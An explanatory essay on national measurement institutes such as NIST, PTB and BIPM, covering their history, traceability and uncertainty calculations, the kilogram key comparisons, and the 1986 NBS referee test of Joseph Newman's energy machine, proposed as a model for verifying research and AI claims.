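# Standards institutes such as NIST as a model for verifying scientific and technical claims

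## What national measurement institutes are and which claims they check

A national measurement institute is a public laboratory that keeps a country's standards for quantities such as mass, temperature and voltage. Everyone else checks their instruments against these standards. The institute in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) until 1988. Its best-known counterparts are the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain and the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) in Germany. These laboratories do not compete with the firms whose instruments they check, and most have no power to punish those firms, but manufacturers and their customers still rely on the results. The institutes are therefore a possible model for a body that would check claims in published research or companies' claims about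 AI systems.

National measurement institutes do much the same core work in each country. According to NPL's *Our History*, the British laboratory began in 1900 with the job of verifying instruments, testing materials and determining physical constants, and it still maintains the UK's primary standards. PTB, the successor to the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt of 1887, does the same for Germany. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) places NIST within the Department of Commerce as a laboratory for science, engineering, technology and measurement. Its legal functions, as NIST lists them, include keeping the national standards and comparing other people's standards with them.

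A fourth body, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, links the national institutes. Seventeen states set it up by treaty in 1875. In its early years it supplied member countries with matching metre bars and kilogram weights, and in 1893 the American Office of Weights and Measures redefined the yard and the pound in terms of the copies it had received. Physical constants have since replaced the metal objects, and much of the Bureau's work is now comparing national standards and computing the world's reference time.

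### Why governments founded them around 1900

By the 1890s trade and industry depended on measurements that nobody could authoritatively check. William Mason, who taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, complained in 1892 that he had found eight "authoritative" values for the US gallon, two of them in Treasury reports. He used a ninth that he had determined himself. According to NIST's official history of the Bureau, which also recounts Mason's complaint, surveyors in Brooklyn recognised four different lengths of the foot as legal in 1902. Some strips of land there went untaxed because they did not legally exist after two surveys in different units.

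The most expensive problems involved electrical goods. The physicist Henry Rowland told Congress in 1900 that the electric light companies had agreed among themselves to call a lamp drawing 10 amperes at 45 volts a 2,000-candlepower lamp. By British or German standards, it gave 400 to 500. The United States had no usable standard for light that customers could use to dispute the rating. There were private testing agencies, but a writer in *Scientific American* in 1896 judged their standards subjective and far below those of Europe's government bureaus.

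Even makers of good instruments had trouble getting their calibrations accepted. The Reichsanstalt used an American ammeter, the Weston, for its own precision work but refused to accept the manufacturer's calibration. American firms regularly sent their instruments to Germany for recalibration before selling them, even to American customers, because buyers either did not know the makers' standards or did not accept them.

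In 1884 the electrical manufacturer Werner Siemens offered the German government land worth half a million marks, and the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz became the first president of the institute built on it, according to *Die Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt*. Carhart (1900), who spent several months there as a guest, described its work in *The Imperial Physico-Technical Institution in Charlottenburg* as physical research, the supply of standards and the verification of precision instruments. In Britain, a Treasury committee under Lord Rayleigh recommended a national laboratory in 1898, to be run under the control of the Royal Society, according to The National Archives' *Records of the National Physical Laboratory*. The US Congress chartered its own bureau on 3 March 1901. The bureau opened with a staff of 12, according to NIST's *The Founding*, and its first task was to improve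 the standards of electrical measurement.

This story calls for some caution, because most of the testimony came from people who wanted Congress to pay for a laboratory, and the Bureau itself published the history that collects it. Advocates credited the Reichsanstalt with the tripling of German instrument and optical glass exports in a decade, but a rising chemical and engineering industry would have exported more anyway. The fact that American firms sent instruments to Berlin is harder to discount, because doing so cost them time and money.

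### NIST at present

NIST's director is also Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, a post the president fills with the Senate's consent. Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University, has held it since May 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 2,729 positions, equivalent to 2,547 full-time staff, for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

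The headline budget for that year, $1,847.1 million, is misleading because more than a third of it went to one-off projects that members of Congress had added. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a total of $1,183.9 million without those projects, of which $843.9 million goes to the laboratories. Only about two-fifths of the laboratory money, $332 million, pays for what the agency calls core metrology and measurement services, the part closest to the founders' purpose. The rest covers fields such as cybersecurity, quantum technology, fire research and AI.

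NIST also lost more than 700 people during 2025, and its staff fell by 17%, according to federal personnel data reported by Zhang (2026) in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*. For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $853.9 million, cutting core metrology by $52.9 million and increasing funding for AI. House appropriators proposed $1,025.2 million, again excluding the one-off projects. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reported that the Senate committee released its draft only on 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year. Congress had until 11 December to settle the funding.

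### Five roles, and one thermometer

The word "standards" in NIST's name can be confusing because it covers at least five kinds of work, and different organisations do most of them. When the National Bureau of Standards described the American measurement system in 1975, it treated standards-writing bodies, testing laboratories, state weights-and-measures offices, regulators and itself as separate institutions. An ordinary digital fever thermometer involves the work of nearly all of them.

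A measurement institute maintains the temperature standard that thermometers are checked against. It reproduces fixed temperatures, such as the one at which ice, water and vapour coexist, and calibrates reference thermometers against them. A thermometer manufacturer, or a laboratory that serves it, uses one of these reference thermometers to set up the production line. By 1950, NIST's work already included calibrating master clinical thermometers, according to its publication *The National Bureau of Standards at Mid-Century*.

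A committee has to decide how much error to allow in a fever thermometer, because the limit depends on what doctors need and what makers can achieve at a reasonable price, and measurement alone cannot settle that. The committee publishes its decision as a documentary standard, which is a written specification. In the United States, the private organisation ASTM International publishes one for electronic patient thermometers that sets a maximum error of 0.1 °C between 37 and 39 °C. NIST contributes to documentary standards mainly by sitting on other organisations' committees, and its information quality guidelines mention memberships in many standards development organisations. In information security, however, NIST itself writes standards and guidelines for federal agencies.

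To test the thermometers, a laboratory puts a sample of them in a stirred water bath beside a reference thermometer and notes the differences at several temperatures. An independent body may then certify the model, which means stating that it meets the written specification. NIST calibrates instruments for paying customers and publishes lists of validated products in a few fields, but it does not generally certify household goods. Commercial laboratories do most product testing. An accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods and formally recognises its competence for particular tests. NIST runs one accreditation programme, and private accreditors run others.

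The US Food and Drug Administration, a regulator, decides whether a shop may sell the thermometer. It can demand evidence before a sale and act against the maker afterwards. NIST can do neither. Its *Summary Report on Scientific Integrity* calls the agency "non-regulatory", meaning that it cannot ban a product, fine its maker or compel a firm to submit anything for measurement. The law of 1901 gave the Bureau no policing powers and left enforcement to the states.

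When fire destroyed more than 1,500 buildings in Baltimore in 1904, crews came from as far away as New York with hoses that mostly did not fit the hydrants. The Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, had collected more than 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling and helped choose a national standard, but it had no power to make cities replace their hydrants. However, firms can bring instruments to a non-regulatory laboratory without risking a fine. Imperial Germany also separated regulation from research. A commission in Berlin regulated and inspected weights and measures, while the Reichsanstalt did research and calibration. But Germany merged the two bodies in 1923, and PTB, its current national institute, still assesses the designs of some instruments before makers may sell them for use in trade.

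### Four kinds of claim

What a measurement institute can settle depends on what somebody is claiming. Take four statements that a worried parent might meet:

- The water in this calibration bath is at 37.00 °C.
- This thermometer reads correctly to within 0.1 °C.
- Bringing down a fever with drugs does not prolong the illness.
- This medical chatbot gives safe advice about a feverish child.

They are, in order, the value of a quantity, the performance of a product, a research finding and a property of an AI system.

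The bath is the easiest to check, and the checkers' skill has little to do with it. Everyone in the dispute means the same thing by a degree, and the reference for it is independent of them all. The measurement is easy to repeat, and the water behaves the same way whoever holds the thermometer. Under NIST policy, a measurement result is complete only when a quantitative statement of uncertainty accompanies it, which lets people calculate whether chance could explain a disagreement. Suppose the manufacturer reports 37.00 °C and the institute 37.30 °C for the same bath at the same moment, each with an uncertainty of 0.02 °C. The gap is far too large for chance, so at least one of them has made a mistake and can look for it.

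Testing a claim about a product requires choosing which properties to measure, under what conditions, and what result is good enough. A thermometer may pass in a stirred bath and fail in a restless child's mouth, and its maker can always answer a bad result by saying that the laboratory tested the wrong thing. The promoters of AD-X2, a battery additive that NBS tested in the 1950s, made this argument. The choices can be written down in advance as test methods, and the U.S. Code makes developing methods for testing materials, equipment and systems one of NIST's functions.

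The claim about fever is broader than a claim about an object in a laboratory, because it covers patients nobody has examined. An outsider can recompute the result from the original data. NIST's information quality guidelines require only this kind of "reproducibility", meaning that an independent analysis of the same data by the same methods would give similar results. A study can pass that check and still be wrong about new patients. Repeating the study with new patients is a stronger but much slower check, and a different result may come from an error in the first study or a real difference between the patients. NIST has always judged one narrow kind of published research, findings that can be reduced to a number, as part of its work evaluating physical constants and the properties of materials.

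"Safe advice" has no unit of measurement. A chatbot's answer may change with the wording of the question, and the company may replace the model next month. If the developer has seen the test questions, a good score may reflect memorized answers. Some claims about AI systems are easier to check. The share of faces that a program misidentifies in a fixed set of photographs is nearly as definite as a temperature, and NIST's AI unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can count such errors as well as anyone. It is harder to determine from that count whether the system is safe.

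### The proposal

The strongest case for extending the model is that a publicly funded body with real expertise and no stake in the answer could settle claims that sellers, their rivals and laboratories paid by the seller cannot settle credibly, however honest they are. A seller has a reason to report good results, and buyers know it, so they have little reason to believe even a true report. A rival's report has the opposite bias. A commercial laboratory that depends on the seller's fees has at least some reason to please the seller.

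Honest sellers have the most to gain from independent checks. The Reichsanstalt found Weston's ammeter good enough to rely on, but still gave no weight to his word about its calibration. Public money matters because the result of a check is useful to every buyer, while no single buyer has much reason to pay for it. The institute also needs expertise. Lyman Gage, the Treasury Secretary who brought the bill of 1900 to Congress, defended the director's salary by arguing that unless the director was at least as good as the men in private firms, he would not have the community's respect and confidence.

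National measurement institutes have "no stake in the answer" only in the sense that they have no stake in one firm's success over another's. NIST's declared mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness, and the founders of the German and British laboratories also had national trade in mind. Around 1900, neutrality between firms was enough for American manufacturers to accept calibrations from a German institute that openly served their competitors. But any other good laboratory could have exposed a false calibration by measuring the same instrument. If only one body could check a claim, no other laboratory could catch its errors, and people would have to trust its rules and its independence instead.

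NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) prohibits political interference in research and forbids officials to use their authority over priorities to suppress findings that may affect corporate or other interests. Panels of the National Research Council, an outside scientific body, have reviewed NIST's laboratories since 1959. But the 2024 order is an internal document, and NIST is led by a political appointee and depends on Congress for its budget every year.

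## How laboratories are made to agree: traceability, uncertainty and comparisons

Measurement institutes document how each result connects to the definition of its unit, so that outsiders can check every step for mistakes. They also regularly measure the same objects and publish the differences between their results. Mass is a good example of both practices, because the institutes adopted a new definition of the kilogram in 2019 and are still finding out how closely their measurements can agree under it.

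### From the kilogram to the factory floor

Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). According to *The New Kilogram Definition and its Implications for High-Precision Mass Tolerance Classes*, the cylinder's mass was changing relative to similar cylinders, but it still counted as exactly one kilogram. Since 20 May 2019 the kilogram has been defined by fixing the Planck constant, a quantity from quantum physics, at 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

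To use this definition, a laboratory needs an apparatus that links the constant to the mass of an object. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) describes the two main methods. A Kibble balance compares the weight of a metal kilogram with an electromagnetic force, and electrical quantum standards tie the size of that force to the Planck constant. In the other method, physicists work out how many atoms a nearly perfect silicon sphere contains and add up their masses, which also follow from the Planck constant.

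Any institute with such an apparatus could in principle issue its own kilogram, but the early results did not agree well enough. Stock and Davidson (2026) recall in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* that the eight measurements of the Planck constant available in 2017 differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. The institutes therefore use a common "consensus value" and update it after each round of comparisons. Under the value in force since 1 March 2026, an object with the mass of the old cylinder counts as 1 kg minus 12 micrograms (billionths of a kilogram), with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

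According to NIST's *Calibration of Mass Standards*, the agency transfers the consensus value to a pool of platinum-iridium and stainless-steel kilograms, from which it makes working standards. A calibration laboratory sends NIST its reference weight and gets it back with a report of the weight's mass and uncertainty. The laboratory uses it to calibrate its working weights, then uses those to calibrate the test weights of, for example, a food factory. Someone at the factory puts a test weight on the packing-line scale and records the scale's error. After a set period, the weights go back up the chain for recalibration.

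The layers protect the best standards from wear. BIPM has 12 working standards in three tiers and uses the top three standards only once every five years. If handling has changed the mass of a weight in a lower tier, BIPM can detect the change by comparing the weight with one in the tier above.

A result is traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations connects it to a recognised reference, with the uncertainty stated at each step. According to *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021), only results can be traceable, not instruments or laboratories. Buying a weight that NIST has calibrated does not by itself make a factory's results traceable, because the factory may have since dropped the weight or put it on a faulty scale. For every link in the chain, somebody has to specify the property measured, the measuring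 system, the result with its uncertainty, and the reference. They also need routine checks showing that the instrument and the reference were both working normally at the time.

NIST vouches only for the traceability of its own results and those of a few official joint programmes. The supplier of a result must support the claim that it is traceable, and the user must judge that claim. Some firms cite the number of a NIST test report as proof of traceability, but NIST rejects this practice because the number is not evidence of what happened after the instrument left its laboratory.

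A traceable result can be too uncertain to be useful, because traceability does not limit uncertainty. For weights and measures work, NIST's *Good Measurement Practice for Ensuring Metrological Traceability* (2019) recommends an uncertainty of less than a third of the error that the rules allow. If the same limit were applied to a fever thermometer with a permitted error of 0.1 °C, the uncertainty of the test would have to be less than about 0.03 °C.

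### How uncertainties combine

Each laboratory in the chain estimates a standard uncertainty, u, which is roughly the standard deviation of the errors it expects to make. Independent errors sometimes cancel, so the total is smaller than their sum. Laboratories add the squares and take the square root:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

Suppose the consensus value contributes 20 µg of uncertainty, NIST's weighing of the calibration laboratory's kilogram adds 15 µg, and that laboratory's weighing of the factory's kilogram adds 60 µg. The total is √(20² + 15² + 60²) = 65 µg, compared with 95 µg for the plain sum. Because the largest term dominates, a perfect consensus value would reduce the total only to 62 µg. This factory would gain far more from careful weighing at the calibration laboratory than from a better consensus value.

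Calibration reports usually give an expanded uncertainty, U = k·u, where k is usually 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within U of the result about 95% of the time. In the example, the report for the factory's weight would give its mass ± 130 µg.

When BIPM weighed other institutes' kilograms in 2025, its weighing machine contributed uncertainties of 1 µg for the position of the weight, 0.2 µg for its centre of gravity and 0.5 µg for random scatter. Possible drift of the reference weight added another 1 µg, for a combined uncertainty of 1.5 µg. Linking the reference weight to the Planck constant added terms of 1, 6 and 10 µg, which raised the combined uncertainty to 12 µg. BIPM could therefore measure the difference between two kilograms about eight times more precisely than the mass of either.

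The formula works only if somebody has thought of every important source of error and the errors are independent. The committee in charge of the kilogram evidently does not trust it completely. The 2026 consensus value comes from an average of three comparisons, and the formula gives this average a standard uncertainty of 4.7 µg. The committee instead uses 20 µg, a typical figure for one mature experiment, which seems wise after the disagreements of 2017. To keep the consensus value stable, the committee also limits each change to 5 µg. The average was 1 kg minus 14.9 µg, but because of this limit the official value is 1 kg minus 12 µg.

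Every change at the top of the calibration chain affects the laboratories below. In March 2026, NIST's *2100 Lab Metrology Info Hour* told American mass laboratories to recalibrate their standards or adjust the values they report. Laboratories lower in the chain could instead allow for the change in their uncertainty budgets, using NIST's figure of 34 µg at 1 kg.

Laboratories traditionally calibrate small weights by dividing the kilogram in many steps, and every step adds uncertainty. A tabletop Kibble balance could replace most of those steps. *First international comparison of three different tabletop Kibble balances* (Konrad, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) compared three such machines on masses between 1 mg and 10 g, and concluded that they could potentially calibrate small weights to the standard of the two highest international accuracy classes.

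### Reference materials

To check its method, a hospital laboratory that measures vitamin D in blood can buy a reference material, which is a sample whose composition an institute has already determined. One NIST material contains 28.8 nanograms of a form of vitamin D per millilitre. For each certified property, the certificate gives a value, an uncertainty and the reference to which the value is traceable. NIST must also establish that the material is uniform down to a stated sample size and stable until its expiry date.

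The certification covers only the named properties. For example, NIST sells a ginger extract with uncertified figures for several of its compounds. Certificates sometimes need correcting. NIST issued one for a cast-iron material in 1999 and replaced it in 2019 after re-evaluating the uncertainties.

To look for bias, an error that pushes every result in the same direction, the hospital laboratory treats the material like a patient's sample and measures it several times. Suppose it gets an average of 31.0 instead of the certified 28.8, and both figures have an expanded uncertainty of 1.0. The difference of 2.2 is larger than the combined uncertainty of √(1.0² + 1.0²) = 1.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The laboratory has probably also been overstating the vitamin D in its patients' blood. It can look for the cause, or correct its results and include the uncertainty of the correction.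 Without the certified value, more repeat measurements would not have exposed the problem, because repetition reduces only random scatter.

A result that matches the certified value is weaker evidence than one that doesn't, because the laboratory may still go wrong at other concentrations, or with blood that contains something the reference material lacks. Possolo and colleagues warn that agreement with a certified value does not show that a method is fit for its purpose.

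### Testing the institutes themselves

The institutes recognise one another's certificates under an arrangement of October 1999, which addresses the problem that once led Americans to send instruments to Berlin. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises BIPM, drew it up. CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) describes it as a technical arrangement between laboratory directors that creates no legal obligations. Institutes from 38 states signed at the start, and by January 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021).

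The evidence comes mainly from key comparisons, which specialist committees choose to test the principal techniques in a field. In each one, institutes measure the same object, or objects that the organiser can compare directly, and the organiser calculates a reference value from the results. An institute's *degree of equivalence* is its deviation from the reference value, together with the uncertainty of that deviation, usually at the 95% level. Regional groups hold their own comparisons and link them to the worldwide ones through institutes that take part in both.

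Each institute also declares what it can measure for customers, over what range and with what uncertainty. CIPM (2023) requires two rounds of peer review for these declarations, first by specialists from the institute's own region and then by those from the other regions. Once the reviewers approve, BIPM enters the declaration in a public database, which also holds the results of the comparisons. The regional group must review the institute's quality management system at least every five years, and it may send experts to visit.

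Peer review among institutes that need one another's approval could easily become lenient. It is harder to be lenient in the comparisons, because BIPM publishes each institute's deviation under that institute's name.

### Scoring a laboratory

Organisers of comparisons often score a laboratory by dividing its deviation from the reference value by the combined expanded uncertainty:

E = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

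The laboratory passes if the size of E is at most 1. Suppose the reference value is 10.00 ± 0.02 and a laboratory reports 10.03 ± 0.04. Its score is 0.03 / √(0.04² + 0.02²) = 0.67, so it passes. Another laboratory also reports 10.03, but with an uncertainty of only ± 0.01. Its score is 0.03 / √(0.01² + 0.02²) = 1.34, so it fails because it overstated its precision.

A laboratory can abuse this rule by stating a large uncertainty. If it reported 10.30 ± 0.50, it would score 0.60 and pass, although its value is ten times further off. However, a customer who needs a result to within 0.05 can see from the stated uncertainty that they should go elsewhere. Organisers can also set entry conditions. The 2024 kilogram comparison was open only to institutes with a standard uncertainty below 200 µg and a peer-reviewed publication about their apparatus.

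### The kilogram comparison of 2024

Ten institutes took part in that comparison, which *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. Each determined the mass of one or two of its own kilogram weights with its own apparatus and sent them to BIPM, where staff weighed them against one another in groups and measured 468 differences. The institutes then checked whether their weights had changed during the trip. BIPM's own reference weight only had to stay stable, because any error in its assumed mass would have affected all the institutes' weights equally and cancelled out.

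The reference value was an average of the results that gave more weight to those with smaller uncertainties. The table gives six of the ten results. The last column is much like the size of E, except that the calculation of U accounts for most institutes' results being part of the average.

| Institute | Method | Deviation (µg) | U (µg) | Size of deviation ÷ U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (United States) | Kibble balance | −4.3 | 23.6 | 0.18 |
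| PTB (Germany) | Silicon sphere | −7.8 | 24.1 | 0.32 |
| CMS/ITRI (Chinese Taipei) | Silicon sphere | +14.7 | 75.3 | 0.20 |
| NIM (China) | Joule balance, a type of Kibble balance | −21.5 | 57.2 | 0.38 |
| METAS (Switzerland) | Kibble balance | −40.4 | 107.5 | 0.38 |
| NRC (Canada) | Kibble balance | +20.2 | 19.8 | 1.02 |

The Swiss result was twice as far from the reference value as the Canadian one, but it is unremarkable because the Swiss institute claimed much less precision. The Canadian result falls just outside its 95% range. This is weak evidence of a fault, because even if every institute had judged its uncertainty correctly, at least one of ten independent results would fall outside its range about 40% of the time. The results as a whole passed a statistical test of consistency.

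The Chinese institute had sent a second weight, but its results for the two weights differed by 195 µg. It found no anomaly in its measurements, and the organisers could not identify a clear cause, so both sides agreed to leave the second weight out. Dropping an unexplained result is normally bad practice, but the report gives the number and the reason for leaving it out, so readers can disagree with the decision.

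In the 2021 comparison, the kilogram of PTB, the German institute, came out 50 µg below Canada's, nearly three times the combined standard uncertainty of 18 µg. The comparison could not show which was wrong. PTB later investigated the X-ray system it used to measure the thin surface layer on its silicon spheres and found that its analysis had underestimated the oxygen there. Correcting this added about 14 µg to the mass of the layer. PTB concluded that a similar error had affected its results in 2019 and 2021. By 2024 the gap with Canada had narrowed to 28 µg.

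PTB had claimed high precision in the earlier rounds, so its results carried a lot of weight in the reference values. The 2026 consensus value still draws on the reference values from 2019 and 2021. Judging by PTB's weight in them, the error probably lowered the average of the three comparisons by about 3 µg. This shift is well within the 20 µg that the committee allows, and it is a good reason not to use the smaller figure from the formula.

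### When agreement is not enough

Laboratories can all agree and still be wrong. Before 2019, every institute in the world could have matched the kilogram cylinder near Paris perfectly while the cylinder changed. The silicon sphere at CMS/ITRI in Chinese Taipei is a more recent example of this risk. CMS/ITRI measured only the sphere's surface layer, using reference samples that PTB had calibrated, and took the volume, atomic spacing and other properties from PTB. If PTB had made a mistake in those values, both institutes could have reported the same wrong answer. Agreement between them is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between PTB's sphere and NIST's Kibble balance, which depend on very different measurements.

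Independent methods make a shared error less likely but cannot rule it out. The CIPM says a reference value is usually a good approximation to the true unit, though not necessarily the best one. *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons* notes that the arrangement does not prescribe how to calculate the reference value. In exceptional cases a committee may decide that no reference value is appropriate and publish only the differences between pairs of institutes. Good laboratories can also keep disagreeing by more than their stated uncertainties, as they have over the gravitational constant.

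Comparisons also need a well-defined measurand, the exact quantity that everyone is trying to measure. Possolo and colleagues give the example of a technician who counts 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells. The usual formula for random counts gives an uncertainty of about 8. But neutrophils vary in appearance, so two technicians may count different cells. A unit of measurement can't resolve that difference, so they need a common reference for what a neutrophil looks like, such as varied images with a description of the identifying features.

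The result can then be traceable to that reference, if people in the field accept the reference. Traceability can therefore extend well beyond physics, to the identity of a plant species or a base in a strand of DNA. It cannot help two laboratories that define the property they are measuring differently. Government institutes also face this problem when they jointly test AI models.

### Quantum hardware

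National institutes are trying to agree on what to measure in quantum computers before the market has settled on a design. Companies are building them from superconducting circuits, silicon, trapped ions, neutral atoms and light. Common performance figures include how long a quantum bit keeps its state and how often an operation gives the right result. But *Metrology for Quantum Hardware Standardization* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that these figures vary even within one type of machine, and that comparing different types is not straightforward.

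The institutes of the G7 countries and Australia signed an agreement in Paris on 15 October 2025 to work on the problem together, under the name NMI-Q. Their experts plan to develop test methods and try them in interlaboratory comparisons. Methods that prove reliable can then go to a joint committee of the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes documentary standards but does not run experiments. Product certification would come last. In practice the stages overlap, and the joint committee already has a working group on quantum computing benchmarks. Kaneko compares NMI-Q to VAMAS, a programme that grew out of the 1982 G7 summit and has done similar work for advanced materials.

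Working this early means accepting weaker measurements at first. According to BIPM, Barbara Goldstein of NIST argued at a workshop before the launch that new technologies need some way to make measurements, even untraceable ones, and results that can be compared across vendors. Without a traceable reference, however, laboratories that follow the same protocol may repeat the same error. An early benchmark could also favour whichever design was ahead when the committee wrote it.

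Kaneko, who works at one of the founding institutes, expects objective benchmarks to reduce hype and make comparisons fairer. NMI-Q's early priorities are to set up its working areas and launch its first projects, so there is little evidence yet that it will succeed. But waiting for the market to settle would let sellers choose the figures, as they did with electric lamps in the 1890s.

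## Testing one disputed claim: the referee test

In a referee test, a neutral laboratory makes measurements to settle a dispute such as a lawsuit. Unlike laboratories in a key comparison, which all want to know how well they agree, the two sides in a lawsuit want to win, and the loser has a reason to attack the measurements. In 1986 NBS carried out a referee test on the "energy machine" of Joseph Newman, a Mississippi inventor who said it produced more energy than it used.

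### How the machine came to NBS

In 1980, Newman applied for a patent on a machine that he theorized turned some of its own matter into energy by releasing "gyroscopic particles". The US Patent and Trademark Office rejected the application because such a machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, and Newman sued in 1983.

The judge asked a former Commissioner of Patents, William Schuyler, to assess the evidence. Newman had reports of tests, some of them from universities, in which the machine delivered more electrical energy than its batteries supplied. The opposing evidence was an affidavit in which an NBS employee called the result impossible. According to *Newman v. Quigg* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, 1989), Schuyler found no support for Newman's theory, but he found "overwhelming" evidence that the machine worked and no factual evidence against it. The Patent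 Office was right about the physics, but it had no measurements of its own to counter Newman's.

The judge rejected some of Schuyler's findings and in October 1985 ordered Newman to give NBS a working model. The Patent Office had wanted NBS to have the machine for at least seven months, with permission to destroy it, and to bar Newman from bringing an expert. In *In re Newman* (1986), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed that a test was reasonable but objected to the conditions. *In Re Newman* (Kramer, 1988) explains that the patent depended on whether the machine worked, which NBS could test without taking it apart to learn why. The court was also troubled that an NBS spokesman had already criticised the machine to reporters and that another employee had criticised it in an affidavit without having seen it.

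### The question and the plan

NBS accepted the job only after the Commissioner of Patents pleaded in person, according to *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), the decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The physicist Robert Hebner led the team of three. When Newman came to the laboratory on 10 February 1986 to set up his machine, Hebner asked him where to measure its output. Newman's lawyer advised him not to answer, and they left.

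Without an answer, "output" could mean several things. At the trial, Roger Hastings, a physicist who testified for Newman, counted coil heat, bearing friction and sharp "back spikes" of current as output, along with useful power. Before the test, Newman's lawyer had sent NBS only a few pages from Newman's book. Those pages described how Newman had lit a fluorescent tube by placing it across the machine's coil, so Hebner decided to connect a resistor across the coil and measure the power the resistor received.

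NBS set this out in a test plan dated 20 March, which included a wiring diagram, and submitted it to the court before starting. Newman did not object. He had insisted on the right to watch, but neither he nor any representative attended during the three months of testing.

The plan reduced the dispute to whether the resistor received more power than the batteries supplied. NBS could answer that without deciding whether gyroscopic particles exist, and someone who doubted the laws of thermodynamics could still accept a wattmeter's reading.

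### Measuring a spiky signal

In Newman's machine, current from 116 nine-volt batteries passed through a large coil and made a magnet rotate. The magnet turned a switch. In each revolution, the switch reversed the current twice and broke the connection repeatedly, so the current came in 24 pulses.

These pulses made the power hard to measure. Power at any instant is voltage multiplied by current, and an instrument must track both through every pulse to get the average right. In *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986) found peaks about ten times the signal's effective (root-mean-square) value, compared with 1.4 times for household mains electricity. Many instruments give wrong readings on such signals, which may be why earlier testers had found a gain in energy.

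Because the machine was one of a kind, the team measured both input and output in at least two nearly independent ways. For the input they used two wattmeters. One, developed at NBS, sampled the voltage and current and multiplied the numbers digitally, while the other, a modified commercial instrument, multiplied the signals in an analogue circuit. For the output they had three methods:

- An "active attenuator" scaled down the voltage across the resistor so that a voltmeter could read it.
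- A thermal element let the current warm a small heater and measured the temperature, which depends on the power however spiky the signal is.
- A pair of large resistors replaced the single one. This arrangement was convenient, but the team knew that it overstated the output.

The spikes in the input current would have disrupted the wattmeters, so the team filtered out the highest frequencies, which also removed some real power. Using matched filters, they found that the power above 8,000 hertz was less than 3% of the power below it. The filtering therefore made the input look slightly too small, which favoured Newman. The power consumed by the measuring circuit roughly cancelled this error by making the input look too large.

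Hebner and colleagues then checked for mistakes they might have overlooked. The battery voltage was nearly constant, so multiplying it by the average current should have come close to the wattmeter reading. In one check, 806 volts and 5.2 milliamperes gave 4.2 watts, against 3.9 on the wattmeter. They also measured the output with one of the input wattmeters, and it agreed with the usual voltmeter. To make sure they had not confused power leaving the batteries with power entering them, they replaced the machine with a resistor, which could only consume power. The sign of the reading stayed the same. Finally, they sent a signal from a generator through all the instruments in their working positions, and the readings differed by less than 1%.

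### The result

The machine's efficiency is its output power divided by its input power. The team combined the random errors using the formula that calibration laboratories use. Errors of 2.5% for the input and 2.5% for the attenuator gave 3.5%, which the team rounded up to 4%. They treated known biases separately. The table shows the highest efficiency measured with each output method.

| Output method | Highest reading | Known bias | Corrected efficiency |
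|---|---|---|---|
| Active attenuator | 60% | None | 60 ± 4% |
| Thermal element | 64% | +5% | 59 ± 4% |
| Pair of resistors | 77% | +10% | 67 ± 6% |

Across all the runs, the corrected efficiencies ranged from 27% to 67%, and the machine lost between 2.2 and 4.9 watts. Efficiency depended on the resistor and on the condition of adhesive tape on the rotating switch. Sparks gradually burned the tape away, and the team kept replacing it because the machine ran best with fresh tape.

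One small criticism of the corrections is that Hebner and colleagues subtracted the biases as percentage points, although they had estimated them as proportions of the reading. If a reading of 77% is a tenth too high, the true value is 70%, not 67%. But even the uncorrected 77% is far below the 100% that Newman had to exceed. Anyone can check this because NBS published the individual readings. The readings also show errors in later accounts, such as the 87% efficiency given in IPWatchdog's *The Patent Law of Perpetual Motion* (2011).

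The team limited their finding to the single device they tested. NBS's director, Ernest Ambler, was less careful in his foreword, where he wrote that NBS could think of no way to build "this or any other device" that would violate the conservation of energy. Physicists would agree with him, but three months of measurements on one machine could not establish a claim about all devices. The appeals court had already complained about NBS staff, so it was also unwise to give Newman another reason to say that the laboratory had prejudged his machine.

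### The inventor's reply

Newman called the results part of "a conspiracy against me" and said he would ask a court to have the test equipment tested, according to Invention & Technology's *Is It Perpetual Motion?* At the trial in December 1986, his side objected that NBS had grounded the machine, which his wiring diagrams did not show, and had filtered out the back spikes, which might have been recharging the batteries.

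The objection about earthing was weak, because Newman had earthed the machine himself when he set it up in February, and the published plan showed the connection. The objection about spikes is harder to dismiss, because Hastings placed them in the megahertz range and NBS had designed its voltage divider to be accurate up to 5,000 hertz. The comparison of high and low frequencies therefore does not rule out everything he described. NBS also did not measure battery life, although Newman's witnesses said they had seen exhausted batteries recover after running his machine.

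The District Court accepted that the machine might run longer on dry batteries than some others. But Newman had applied for a patent on a machine that produced more usable energy than it took in, and the court held that NBS had measured this accurately and had no reason to measure anything else. It called the later objections "specious", mainly because Newman had seen the plan and kept silent. In 1989 the appeals court upheld the refusal of the patent.

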